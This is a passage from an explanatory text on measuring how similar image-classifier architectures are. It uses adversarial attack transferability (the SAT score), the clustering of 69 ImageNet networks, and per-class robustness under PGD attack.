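Reordering or rescaling neurons therefore does not produce a different solution in any useful sense. Two networks with different decision boundaries are different solutions because they classify some images differently, whether or not a test set contains those images. Networks that compute exactly the same function through different intermediate steps are a borderline case. The difference matters for interpreting the layers or reusing them for another task, but comparing the networks' outputs cannot detect it.

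### Similarity by attack transferability

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, use attacks to compare decision boundaries. They attack networks A and B separately and then test each attacked image on the other network. If x_A is an image altered to fool A, and x_B one altered to fool B, their similarity score is

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\max\Big\{\varepsilon_s,\;\frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\big(\mathbb{I}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbb{I}[B(x_A)\neq y]\big)\Big\}$$

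Here X_AB is the set of images that both networks originally classify correctly, y is the correct class, and 𝕀 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The small constant ε_s avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The score is the logarithm of the average transfer rate in percent. If attacks on A fool B on 10% of images and attacks on B fool A on 20%, the average is 15% and the score is about 2.7. The maximum is log 100, or about 4.6.

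Hwang and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with 50-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. They compared 69 public ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, leaving out networks trained with extra data or with another network as teacher. This selection removes much of the influence of clean accuracy. They also trained several versions of the same architecture to measure the effect of training. The percentages in the table are average scores converted back into transfer rates.

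| Difference between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimiser settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as augmentation or self-supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average across all pairs of the 69 classifiers was 2.73, which corresponds to a transfer rate of about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture separates networks more than training does. But the 69 classifiers also differ in their training, so architecture doesn't account for the whole difference.

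This is consistent with the evidence that training can change overall robustness more than architecture does. Two networks can be equally easy to fool but require different perturbations, and SAT measures whether the same perturbations fool both.

Hwang and colleagues then described each network by 13 design choices and tested which best predicted the similarity scores. The basic architecture family mattered most. The design of the input layer mattered about as much as the choice of normalisation, activation function or attention.

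They also sorted the networks into ten clusters. Four of these are most relevant to all-MLP networks:

| Typical input layer | Some members of the cluster |
|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches | ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S, DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ViT-S/16 |
| 4-pixel patches | ResMLP-B24, Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T |
| Several 3 by 3 convolutions | ConvMixer, ResNeSt-50, NFNet-L0 |
| One 7 by 7 convolution | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 |

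The smaller ResMLP and gMLP share a cluster with plain vision transformers, although neither has attention. The larger ResMLP-B24 is in another cluster with a CNN and a transformer. Token mixing alone therefore doesn't determine which cluster a network is in. ConvMixer is a CNN and shares its cluster with several other CNNs.

The clusters are only a rough guide, because the method assigns every network to one of ten, even if the network fits none of them well. A ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, for example, is in a cluster with several CNNs.

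MLP-Mixer isn't among the 69 networks, probably because the standard Mixer-B/16 doesn't reach the 79% required by the selection rules without extra data. It would most likely belong to the cluster that contains ResMLP-S24 and DeiT, since its 16-pixel patches, constant resolution, GELU, LayerNorm and final average are all typical of that cluster. Benz and colleagues found that attacks made on ViTs fooled Mixers more often than attacks made on ResNets did, which fits this prediction.

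Networks that differ in vulnerability also seem to differ somewhat in which ordinary images they misclassify. Averaging networks' outputs helps most when the networks err on different images. When Hwang and colleagues averaged five networks from a single cluster, the error rate fell by 12.6% relative to the networks' average. With five networks from five clusters, it fell by 14.1%. The difference is small, though, and five networks chosen at random did almost as well, with a 14.0% reduction.

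It is unclear whether CKA would give the same groups. Klause and Bunzel used CKA scores to predict, with more than 90% accuracy, whether some attacks would transfer between CNNs, but their results varied considerably between subsets of the data.

### Which classes stay robust under attack?

Benz and colleagues also reported how well each network still recognised each class under PGD attack, and the differences between classes were extreme. ViT-L/16 recognised every "yellow lady's slipper", a kind of orchid, but no "screen".

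To compare networks, Benz and colleagues treated each one's accuracies on the 1,000 classes as a vector and measured the cosine similarity between vectors a and b:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a^{\top}b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The ViTs' and Mixers' vectors were more similar to each other than to those of the ResNets. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 also had relatively similar vectors.

Part of this grouping may reflect how robust the networks are overall. Suppose the accuracies on three classes are 65%, 45% and 25% for a ViT, 60%, 40% and 20% for a Mixer, and 20%, 0% and 0% for a ResNet. All three networks are most accurate on the same class, and the ResNet's accuracies are the Mixer's minus 40 points, with a minimum of zero. Yet the cosine similarity is above 0.99 between the ViT and the Mixer and only 0.80 between the Mixer and the ResNet.

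This is a realistic concern, because the attack fooled the ResNets on far more images than the ViTs or Mixers. Each class also has only 50 validation images, so the ResNets' few remaining correct answers are a noisy measure of which classes they classify best. Giving the ResNets a smaller perturbation budget, so that all networks have the same average accuracy, would show whether Mixers and ViTs do well on the same classes or are only similarly robust overall.
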